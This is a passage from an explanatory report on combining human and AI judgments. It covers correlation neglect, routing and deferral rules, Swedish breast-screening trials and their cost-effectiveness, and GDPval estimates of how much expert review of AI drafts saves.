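| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| 0.35 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.200 |

When the overlap is above 0.35, the AI does better alone than with a person who double-counts. The overlap cannot exceed 0.5 here because the AI has twice as much information as the person, so at 0.5 it already has every cue the person has. At that point, an ideal person would copy the AI.

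Rearranging the formulas gives two conditions for synergy. The team beats the AI alone if

λ < τ_H T / [2τ_A(τ₀ + τ_A)]

and beats the person alone if

λ < 1/2 + τ_A / [2(τ₀ + τ_H)]

In the example these limits are 0.35 and 1.17, so only the comparison with the AI matters. If the AI's precision doubles to 8, the overlap must be below about 0.15 for synergy. If newer systems take in more cues at random from the same pool, as the model assumes, λ should stay roughly constant as AI improves, and AI alone should eventually overtake any person who double-counts. This prediction is less secure if new systems use different evidence, such as data from a new kind of sensor, or if people learn to allow for the overlap.

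A stronger AI can also make the team worse in absolute terms. In this model, that happens only when the person has more than half of the AI's cues and the AI is weak. For the same person and an overlap of 0.8, the loss is 0.333 without AI, 0.344 with an AI of precision 0.2, and 0.352 with an AI of precision 0.7. The better AI repeats more of what the person knows and adds too little new evidence to make up for the double-counting. The person does better with the AI than alone only once its precision exceeds 1.8.

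*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to yes-or-no decisions and includes how much the person trusts the AI. Trust (β) is 1 if the person does not discount the AI's evidence and less than 1 if she undertrusts it. For a person who ignores overlap completely, making a weak AI stronger reduces accuracy when the overlap (λ) exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is 0.5 at full trust and 0.75 when β is 0.5, so some undertrust protects people who ignore overlap from this loss of accuracy.

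But the possible harm is modest. By Kong and colleagues' formula, a person who fully trusts the AI, and would be right 84% of the time alone, would be right about 83% of the time in the worst case. In WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares an AI that repeats a person's thinking to an echo chamber, but in the yes-or-no model, an AI that repeated all of a person's evidence would make her more confident without changing her answer. Her answer changes for the worse when the AI repeats only some of the evidence and that part then outweighs the rest.

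Kong and colleagues also applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o did better alone than with a person, while Llama was near the point where the team and the AI alone do equally well. In a simulation, correcting people's trust in the AI gained about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. Overlap was low in these data, so they give little indication of how much people double-count.

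In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which an AI was more accurate than most radiologists but did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. Access to the AI made them more accurate when it was confident, particularly that a case was negative, and less accurate when it was uncertain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cites the same experiment as evidence of correlation neglect, the tendency to treat overlapping information as independent.

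### Limits of combination rules

Combining judgments with a formula avoids some of these human mistakes, but a formula that uses only the judges' stated probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that every judge is calibrated, so when a judge gives a 90% chance of yes, the answer is yes 90% of the time. They call a fixed rule reliable if, whatever the cases, it is at least as accurate as the worst judge. They show that a reliable rule must always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain or the chosen judge gives exactly a 50% chance.

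The 120 invented cases below show how a reasonable rule can fail.

| Cases | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | All yes |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | All no |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | All no |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 yes, 6 no |

Both judges are calibrated, and each is right on 106 cases. They disagree on 20 cases, where their probabilities of yes average 55% but the correct answer is always no. A rule that averages their probabilities therefore gets all 20 wrong and is right on only 96 cases. Following the more confident judge gives the same result. A firm with records of how both judges did on the same past cases could see this pattern and answer yes only when both judges do, which would get 116 cases right.

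To combine two judgments, a firm needs to know how often each judge is right when the other disagrees. Calibration is not enough because it describes only how often a judge is right overall. According to Peng and colleagues, judgments can be combined successfully if the judges' predictions are independent or if there is data on their joint performance. People and AI models often learn from the same material, so a firm should not assume that their predictions are independent.

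The exception for certainty suggests a simpler arrangement: one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Overriding is safe when a calibrated judge gives a probability of 100%, because such a judge is never wrong at that level, but it may not be safe even at 95%. Real people and models are sometimes certain but wrong, so an employer would still have to check how often the overrides were correct.

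Without confidence ratings, the best simple rule can depend on how often the correct answer is yes. Campagner and colleagues point out that requiring both judges to say yes may help when a disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms. Accepting a yes from either judge may help when the disease is common.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but simple ways of combining judgments may still work well on real cases. In the diagnostic study, mixed groups generally beat individual doctors and models even when every judge had equal weight. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in a tournament where people and models predicted how well new ventures would do. None of the human–model pairs the researchers examined, including the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat Gemini alone.

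An employer therefore needs past cases with known answers that the person and the AI judged separately. For numerical estimates, the employer uses these cases to measure each party's typical error and how strongly the errors are correlated. For yes-or-no questions, the employer has to work out who tends to be right at each combination of answers and confidence levels, which takes more data because some combinations are rare. Zöller and colleagues had about 430 cases for setting their weights, and still could not give each doctor a separate weight. The employer also has to collect new data after switching models, because the new model may make different mistakes.

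## Dividing cases between people and AI

Unlike pooling, routing uses people's time only on the cases it sends to them. A common rule is to keep the model's answer if its confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise have a person decide the case from scratch. A firm can also use a separate program to score each case before the model runs, so that it doesn't pay to run the model on cases that go to people.

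Suppose a tax office receives 100 questions, 50 routine and 50 unusual. An adviser costs $10 per question and a model costs $0.50.

| Who answers | Routine, right out of 50 | Unusual, right out of 50 | Total right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 43 | 42 | 85 | $1,000 |
| Model | 48 | 30 | 78 | $50 |
| Model on routine, adviser on unusual | 48 | 42 | 90 | $525 |

The model is better on routine questions and the adviser is better on unusual ones, so dividing the questions this way gives better results than using either alone, and it costs about half as much as using only the adviser.

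The gain depends on how accurately the router sorts the two kinds of question. A router that assigned half the questions to each party at random would get 81.5 right on average, fewer than the adviser alone. If the router sorts a share q of each kind correctly, and its sorting mistakes are unrelated to which questions each party would get right, the expected number right is 73 + 17q. It beats the adviser only if it sorts more than about 71% of the questions correctly. At 65% it gets 84 right, and some offices would accept one extra mistake for half the price.

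Routing cannot improve accuracy when one party, the person or the AI, is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Donahue and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022, as Ferrario recounts, for any hybrid whose error rate on each type of case lies between the person's and the AI's. Suppose a new model gets 45 of the unusual questions right instead of 30. It now scores 93 alone, so keeping the old routing rule, which still scores 90, makes the results worse.

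The best rule also depends on how much a mistake costs. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. The adviser gets 84% of unusual questions right and the model 60%, so each unusual question sent to the adviser avoids 0.24 mistakes on average. At $10 a question, using the adviser saves money only if a mistake costs more than about $42. If mistakes cost less than that, the office should let the model answer everything, even though 12 more answers would be wrong.

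### The cheapest producer for each problem

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, compare models and experts by the expected cost of one correct answer. For a model m and a problem p, the cost-of-pass is

v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p)

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is 50 cents. If it never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. For a human expert, the cost-of-pass is simply the cost of the expert's time, because Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert always succeeds.

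The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and the expert. Its average over many problems is the average cost per problem when each one goes to whichever model or expert solves it most cheaply. METR therefore describes it as task-by-task routing rather than collaboration within a task.

To estimate these costs, Erol and colleagues ran each of ten models eight times on up to 128 problems from each of six benchmarks. They priced experts using typical hourly rates and times per question, and took the top of each price range. The table shows the average cost per correct answer when a firm has an expert and the single model that gives the lowest cost.

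| Task | Expert alone | Expert and one model | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Questions testing for social bias | $0.10 | $0.006 | GPT-4o |
| Grade-school maths | $3.50 | $0.11 | o3-mini |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | $12 | $0.21 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME) | $20 | $2.03 | o3-mini |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | $58 | $8.07 | o1 |

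On the addition and social-bias questions, some model was always cheaper than the expert. Each of the other four benchmarks had at least one problem that no model solved, so the frontier still included a person.

In the harder rows, most of the remaining cost is human labour. An attempt by o3-mini at an AIME problem cost about 2 cents, and the average of $2.03 per problem is roughly what a firm would pay if the expert took 3 of the 30 problems at $20 each. Making o3-mini free would hardly change the average, but if the model solved one more problem, the average would fall by about a third.

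Erol and colleagues also tried 16 customer-service tasks from an airline and a retailer, where the AI had to use software tools and talk to a simulated customer. They priced a human agent at $2.06 per task, based on six minutes at $20.59 an hour. When they could choose from nine models and the human agent, the average cost per task fell to $0.73.

These figures understate what current models can do. The paper cites sources consulted in February 2026, but the newest model it includes dates from January 2025, and the lowest cost of solving competition maths problems was already halving every few months.

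The calculation assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer at no cost. When Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to guess at random on the multiple-choice science questions, its apparent cost per correct answer was $0.0002, far below the $8.07 in the table. Guesses are almost free, and about a quarter are right. But a firm that does not know the answers cannot tell which guesses are right. If it paid an expert $20 to check each guess, it would spend an average of $80 per correct answer, more than the $58 it would pay the expert to answer the question directly.

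The formula also assumes that retries are independent. A firm facing a new problem usually knows only a model's average success rate on similar ones. If the model always solves half of the firm's problems and never solves the rest, a firm relying on the 50% average would expect two attempts per problem to be enough, but retrying would not solve any more problems. Erol and colleagues avoid this by estimating a success rate for each problem, but they use only eight attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success fails all eight about two thirds of the time, and the frontier is then calculated as if the model could never solve the problem.

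Assuming that experts always succeed makes human work look cheaper than it is. For the science questions, the estimate combines an expert's hourly rate with the time that skilled non-experts took. If experts were right only 80% of the time, their cost-of-pass would be about $73 instead of $58. When Erol and colleagues substituted Indian pay rates, cheap but less accurate models became slightly more attractive, because a firm pays less for an expert when a model fails.

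The frontier is best seen as a lower limit on the cost of routing, because it picks the cheapest producer for each problem using each model's actual results on it, while a working router has to predict those results.

### Learning when to hand a case over

A confidence threshold uses only the model's chance of being wrong, and a person may do no better on the same case. Learning to defer addresses this by training a model together with its rule for handing cases over. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for the approach. The training data consist of past cases with correct answers and the decisions people made on them. In a simple version, training tries to minimise

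model's errors on the cases it keeps + people's errors on the cases they receive + fee × number of cases handed over

Training the model and the handover rule together lets the model specialise. Suppose half of a firm's cases are routine and half unusual, and a small model can learn to get either 80% of both right, or 95% of the routine cases and 50% of the unusual ones. The first version is better alone, with 80% of all cases right against 72.5%. But if a person who is right 85% of the time takes the unusual cases, the second version is better, because the hybrid gets 90% right instead of 82.5%. A developer who trained the model first and added the handover rule later would probably have chosen the first version.

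Firms that rent a model from a provider often cannot retrain it. They can still use post-hoc methods, which leave the model unchanged and learn only when to defer to a person.

The human decisions needed for training can be expensive, particularly with several experts. Standard methods of one common type require a decision from every expert on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method that queries experts selectively. The expected number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of training cases, so four times as many cases would need about twice as many queries. This guarantee holds only if one of the rules available to the method fits the data perfectly.

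After launch, the system receives a person's answer only when it hands a case over. If it stops sending some type of case to staff, it will have no data showing when they get better at it. A firm may therefore need to send people a few such cases from time to time to keep its estimates of their performance current. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* learns from such partial feedback, which may also arrive late.

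Staff also have limited time. If the tax adviser could take only 30 of the 50 unusual questions, the hybrid's expected score would fall from 90 to about 85, no better than the adviser answering everything. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* lets the penalty for handing over a case vary with how busy the reviewers are, so a case worth sending when the queue is empty may not be worth sending when it is long. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each person or model its own long-run workload limit and learns what each is good at as the work proceeds, whereas most earlier methods learned their rules beforehand from stored data.

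People may also become less accurate as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases routing decisions partly on how many cases a person has already handled, and keeps the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. If a tired adviser's accuracy on unusual questions fell below the model's 60%, sending the adviser more of them would cost money and add mistakes.

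### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from a working service comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

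In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Every examination had a human reader, so this is a cautious form of routing in which the score determines only the number of readers.

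About 10% of examinations receive each score, so the rule requires about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200. This 45% cut is close to the 44% reduction in reading workload that the trial reported earlier. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, those earlier results also showed 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused symptoms, so a higher detection rate does not by itself show that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one.

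| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% drop in interval cancers was not. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This result still met the trial's goal of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89.

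MASAI is strong evidence of augmentation, because radiologists with AI found a larger share of cancers while doing much less reading. But it had no AI-alone arm, so it cannot establish synergy, and it cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. Removing one reader from nine in ten examinations is unlikely to raise detection, so the radiologists probably found more cancers because of what the software showed them.

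The risk score seems to direct the second reader to the right women. In the retrospective study of Transpara versions, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but to almost the same share of interval cancers as before.

A score of 10 is too common to serve as a diagnosis, because recalling every woman who received it would mean recalling about 10% of those screened. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 2.2% in the trial's interim analysis, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. An AI-alone service would need a stricter cut-off and would miss some of the cancers among women who scored 10.

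### What sharing the reading costs

Reducing the number of readings does not necessarily save money. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, simulated women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. They modelled the practice at Linköping University Hospital, where two radiologists read examinations with Transpara scores of 8 to 10 and one reads the rest. A radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 examinations an hour, or €2.70 each, while the AI licence costs €1.90 per examination. The rule saves 0.7 readings per examination, worth almost exactly the price of the licence. Over a lifetime of screening for 1,000 women, human reading cost €20,703 less and the AI cost €20,840. MASAI's rule saves 0.9 readings, which at these prices would save about 50 cents per examination after paying for the licence.

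Lyth and colleagues nevertheless estimate a total saving of €59,320 per 1,000 women, because earlier detection makes treatment cheaper. This is probably too high, because they assumed that every extra cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halved the interval cancer rate in their estimate. MASAI later found a reduction of only 12%, and that figure was uncertain.

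They also tested a bolder rule in which the AI alone clears examinations with low scores and one radiologist reads those scored 8 to 10. This rule still saved money in their model, even though they assumed 9% lower detection. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement, called decision referral, in which the AI decides the examinations it is confident about and radiologists read the others. The study simulated this on past examinations and assumed that radiologists would never correct the AI's confident suggestions, so it could not show how radiologists would react to those suggestions.

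Reading is much more expensive in the British model in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026), where each human reading costs £25.11 after allowing for staff mix, workload and the settling of disagreements. AI costs £5.91 per examination: £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff time. At those prices, replacing a reader saves far more than the AI costs.

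This study, unlike MASAI, includes AI alone in its comparison. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The costs and QALYs below are lifetime changes per woman invited, compared with using two readers.

| Strategy | Change in cost | Change in QALYs | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | – | – | 1,545 |
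| One reader and AI | −£31 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two readers and AI | +£73 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |
| AI only | −£160 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |

Both hybrids have fewer deaths than either baseline, so they achieve synergy on health. Hill and Roadevin still rank AI alone first, because they value a QALY at £20,000 and the extra health from human readers costs much more than that per QALY. Adding one reader to the AI costs about £128 per woman, or £12.8 million for 100,000 women. By their estimates, this prevents 29 deaths and yields about 10 QALYs, at £1.3 million each. That is surprisingly few QALYs for 29 prevented deaths, even with future years discounted. But if each prevented death were worth five QALYs, the reader would still cost about £89,000 per QALY. AI alone also stayed first when they doubled the cost of AI.

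The accuracy figures are a weaker point. They come from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that used a different AI system as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The trial therefore did not test AI recalling women without a human check, and the people in that conference may account for some of the accuracy in the AI-only results. Hill and Roadevin also took their licence fee from another product because the maker of the trial's system had not published a price.

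A model for Singapore produced a different ranking, with the hybrid as the best value. MIMS's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* describes this hybrid, in which AI replaces one of the two radiologists and a third radiologist settles disagreements. AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for two radiologists, and produced the most QALYs. But it also raised 4,097 false alarms, substantially more than double reading, and increased total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars, according to *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*. Follow-up tests on healthy women can therefore cost more than AI saves on reading. A stricter cut-off would reduce these tests, but it would also miss some of the extra cancers that AI found.

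## Reviewing AI drafts and redoing the failures

Routing requires predicting whether a human or the model will handle a case better before either has worked on it. If the model instead drafts every task and an expert redoes the failures, the expert can judge the draft itself, but the firm pays for a review every time.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimated how much time and money this workflow would save. They measured how long experts take to do a task and to review the model's version, and how often experts prefer that version. They then combined these figures in a formula rather than running the workflow with real staff.

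### The GDPval benchmark

GDPval consists of 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, usually reference files, and a deliverable such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. OpenAI has released 220 tasks, and the results below come from those.

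Experts in each occupation ranked a model's deliverable against a human professional's without knowing which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original paper, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons.

These scores compare AI alone with people alone. The hybrid results are calculated, and the formula ensures that the hybrid looks good on quality because every finished task is either a draft that an expert judged at least as good as a professional's work, or the professional's own work. The calculation can therefore show whether the hybrid is quicker or cheaper than an expert, but it provides no evidence of synergy.

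### One try and repeated tries

The formula uses four quantities. On the 220 tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the whole task (H) and 109 minutes to review a draft (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one (M), and its acceptance rate (w) was 39%. If the expert reviews one draft and does the task whenever the draft fails, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

The model drafts 100 tasks in about 450 minutes, and the expert reviews the drafts in 10,900. The expert then redoes the 61 that fail from scratch, which takes another 24,644 minutes. The total is about 36,000 minutes, against 40,400 without AI, so the hybrid workflow is 1.12 times as fast.

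The expert could also ask for a new draft after each failure and keep going until one passes. Let E be the expected time for this. Each round takes M + R, and with probability 1 − w the expert is back at the start, so E = M + R + (1 − w)E. Solving for E gives

(M + R)/w

This is the cost-of-pass with the reviewer's time added to every attempt. For GPT-5 it comes to 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as the expert. If the expert stops after n failed drafts and does the task, the expected time is

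(M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ]/w + (1 − w)ⁿH

With GPT-5, two tries give a speedup of 1.21 and three give 1.28.

The table shows Patwardhan and colleagues' results for four OpenAI models. A figure of 2 means twice as fast as the expert, or half the cost, and a figure below 1 means the hybrid is slower or more expensive. The "draft only" columns exclude the time and cost of reviewing drafts and redoing failures.

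| Model | w | Speed, draft only | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, draft only | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

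Reviewing one GPT-4o draft, and redoing the task if the draft fails, takes the expert 464 minutes on average, an hour more than doing the task directly. Requesting new drafts until one passes takes 882 minutes, because the expert has to review eight drafts on average.

The cost columns use the median wage for each occupation. At those wages, the expert's work costs $361 a task and the review costs $86. GPT-5's draft cost about 76 cents. The hybrid does slightly better on cost than on speed because review takes 27% as long as the expert's work but costs only 24% as much. Patwardhan and colleagues think these wages understate what such experienced people charge. If they understate both figures by the same proportion, the ratios barely change.

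The "draft only" columns are the basis for the widely quoted claim that frontier models are roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark, made this claim but noted that the figures exclude human oversight and the work of fitting the model into a workplace. They describe AI alone, and experts ranked its drafts below a professional's work most of the time.

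### When reviewing a draft pays

One try saves time if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which simplifies to

w > (M + R)/H

The time threshold is 113.5/404, or about 28%, using GPT-5's drafting time. The cost threshold is about 24%. GPT-4o falls well short of both, and o4-mini only just passes the time threshold.

If the chance of success never changes, the same threshold applies to every try. An expert who has just rejected a draft faces the same choice as at the start, between paying M + R for another chance and paying H to finish the job. Retrying is therefore worthwhile exactly when the first try was.

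Even if every draft passed, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task, so the speedup could not exceed 404/113.5, or 3.56. Instant drafting would raise that limit only to 3.7. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the limit to Amdahl's law in computing, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by how long the other parts take. Cost could fall by a factor of at most about 4.2, even though GPT-5's drafts cost less than a 400th of what the expert charges.

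All these figures use averages over the 220 tasks, which probably makes the hybrid look too good. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so failures are concentrated in the tasks that take longest to redo.

Suppose half of a firm's tasks take a person 2 hours and half take 12, and drafting and reviewing take 28% of that time. Drafts pass 60% of the time on the short tasks and 20% of the time on the long ones. Applying the one-try formula to the averages, 7 hours and a 40% pass rate, gives 6.16 hours per task, a saving of 12%. But calculating each kind of task separately gives 1.36 hours for the short ones and 12.96 for the long ones, an average of 7.16 hours, so the hybrid is slower than people alone. The firm would do better to ask for drafts only on the short tasks, which would bring the average down to 6.68 hours.

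### When a failed draft can be repaired

The one-try formula charges 404 minutes for every failure. In practice, an expert who finds a section missing from a good report will usually write the section. Lijo therefore lets the cost of dealing with a failed draft vary from nothing to a full redo. If F is the average time it takes, the speedup is

H/(M + R + (1 − w)F)

GPT-5's speedup is 1.12 with a full redo of failed drafts and would be 3.56 if fixing them took no time. A one-hour fix would give about 2.7, and a fix taking half as long as the whole task would give 1.7. Lijo also allows the acceptance rate to exceed the win rate, since a draft can be good enough without beating a professional's. This does not widen the range of speedups, because accepting every draft also gives 3.56.

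The original estimate of 1.12 is thus the most pessimistic point in Lijo's range. Graders' reasons for preferring the human version suggest that the real figure is higher. In a later version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these reasons into types. GPT-5 left out required content in 5.4% of all samples and had broken formatting in 5.1%, but made factual errors in only 2.2%. Bad formatting rarely requires starting over. But the labelled problems were found in less than a fifth of GPT-5's samples, while 61% of its drafts failed, and nobody measured how long the repairs took.

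The 1.12 figure is not a guaranteed minimum either, because an expert might spend two hours trying to fix a draft, give up and then do the whole task, which takes longer than redoing it straight away. Lijo's range also holds review time fixed at 109 minutes, which is only a stand-in figure.

### What the calculation assumes

The 109 minutes come from the graders, who were ranking finished deliverables against each other. Each grader could compare the draft with another version of the same work, often a professional's, which makes omissions easier to notice than they would be for a reviewer at work, who has only the draft. But Patwardhan and colleagues used the time each grader took the first time they saw a task, and someone who reviews the same kind of report every week would be quicker.

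The formula also treats the review as perfect. Lijo points out that any review of limited length misses some errors, so nobody knows how many would remain in the hybrid's output. Reviewers can also reject good drafts, which experts then redo unnecessarily. When other experts re-rated some of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version, 23% of their ratings favored the draft. If those second ratings were right and typical, experts would be redoing about 14% of all tasks unnecessarily, spending an average of 57 minutes on each.

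Like the cost-of-pass calculation, this one assumes that the expert always succeeds and that nobody checks the expert's work. Many firms would have a supervisor review it. If that review also took 109 minutes, human work would take 513 minutes in total, and the one-try speedup with GPT-5 would rise from 1.12 to 1.20. Counting the experts' own failures would increase the hybrid's advantage further.

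The formula for repeated tries also assumes that each new draft has the same 39% chance of passing. As with cost-of-pass, retrying achieves nothing if the model always succeeds on some tasks and never on the rest. In that case, allowing GPT-5 a second try would raise the average time to 429 minutes, more than the expert needs alone. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formula instead underestimates the benefit of retrying, because experts improve their instructions after seeing a bad draft and get faster at reviewing. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on why the draft failed. An expert can easily ask for a missing chart, but asking again may not help if the model cannot do a calculation.

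Every GDPval request contains all the information that the task needs, but the formula leaves out the time it takes to write such a request. One try with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes, so the gain would disappear if the expert had to spend more than 44 extra minutes explaining the task to the model. Shorter requests would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

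Extra drafting, by contrast, adds little time or expense. Each percentage-point increase in GPT-5's acceptance rate saves about 4 minutes per task, and a prompt that told it to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 points. Patwardhan and colleagues also had GPT-5 write four versions and pick the best. The three extra versions would add at most 14 minutes and a few dollars, while having an expert review one of them would add 109 minutes and $86. A firm should therefore let the model discard its own weak drafts wherever it can do so reliably.

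### How bad the failures are

The paper defines w so that the formula counts a draft as acceptable only if it beats the professional's version. But the 39% in the formula probably includes ties, because CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew on 38.8% of tasks. Either standard is high, and a losing draft may still be usable.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of a sample of GPT-5's failures. The shares below for "bad" and "acceptable but subpar" are calculated from their totals.

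| Rating of a losing draft | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Better than the human version after all | 23% |
| Acceptable but subpar | 48% |
| Bad, not fit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | 3% |

If an employer accepted everything in the top two rows, the acceptance rate would be about 82% instead of 39%, assuming the sample was typical. Trying the AI once would then be 2.2 times as fast as the expert, and trying it repeatedly would be 2.9 times as fast. But on roughly 3 tasks in 10, the employer would be accepting worse work than its own staff would have produced. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for routine summaries.

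The other two rows imply that about 18% of all GPT-5's drafts were unfit for use and about 2% were catastrophic. AI alone would have delivered all of them, which is the argument for paying a reviewer. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh any saving in time.

### Results for newer models

Scores have risen steeply since GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does not report speedups or drafting times. The ratios below are this report's own calculations, which use the paper's times and costs for experts and assume that drafting takes as long and costs as much as it did with GPT-5.

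| Model | w (wins or ties) | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The assumed time and cost of drafting affect these ratios only moderately. OpenAI ran its GPT models at a very high reasoning setting, so their drafts may well have taken longer than 4.5 minutes. If GPT-5.5 needed half an hour per draft, its one-try speedup would be 2.0 instead of 2.3. If each draft cost $10, the one-try cost ratio would be 2.4 instead of 2.6. Counting ties as successes matters more. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, notes that the public leaderboard offers both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. Using the win rate alone would lower every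 ratio in the table. Including ties seems right here, since an expert has no reason to redo a draft that is as good as their own.

No comparable figures exist for the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the benchmark adapted by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings, which score models relative to one another. GPT-5.6 Sol is 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 81% of direct comparisons, but these ratings do not measure how often an expert would accept the draft. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the adapted version and took only about half as many steps per task.

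The ceiling limits how much these models can add, whatever their acceptance rates. Redoing failures took most of the hybrid's time with GPT-5, but with GPT-5.5, review takes about 109 of the 175 minutes. Halving that review time would raise the one-try speedup to about 3.4, nearly as much as making every draft acceptable would. For a firm already using such a good model, tools that make drafts easier to check may be worth more than a better model.

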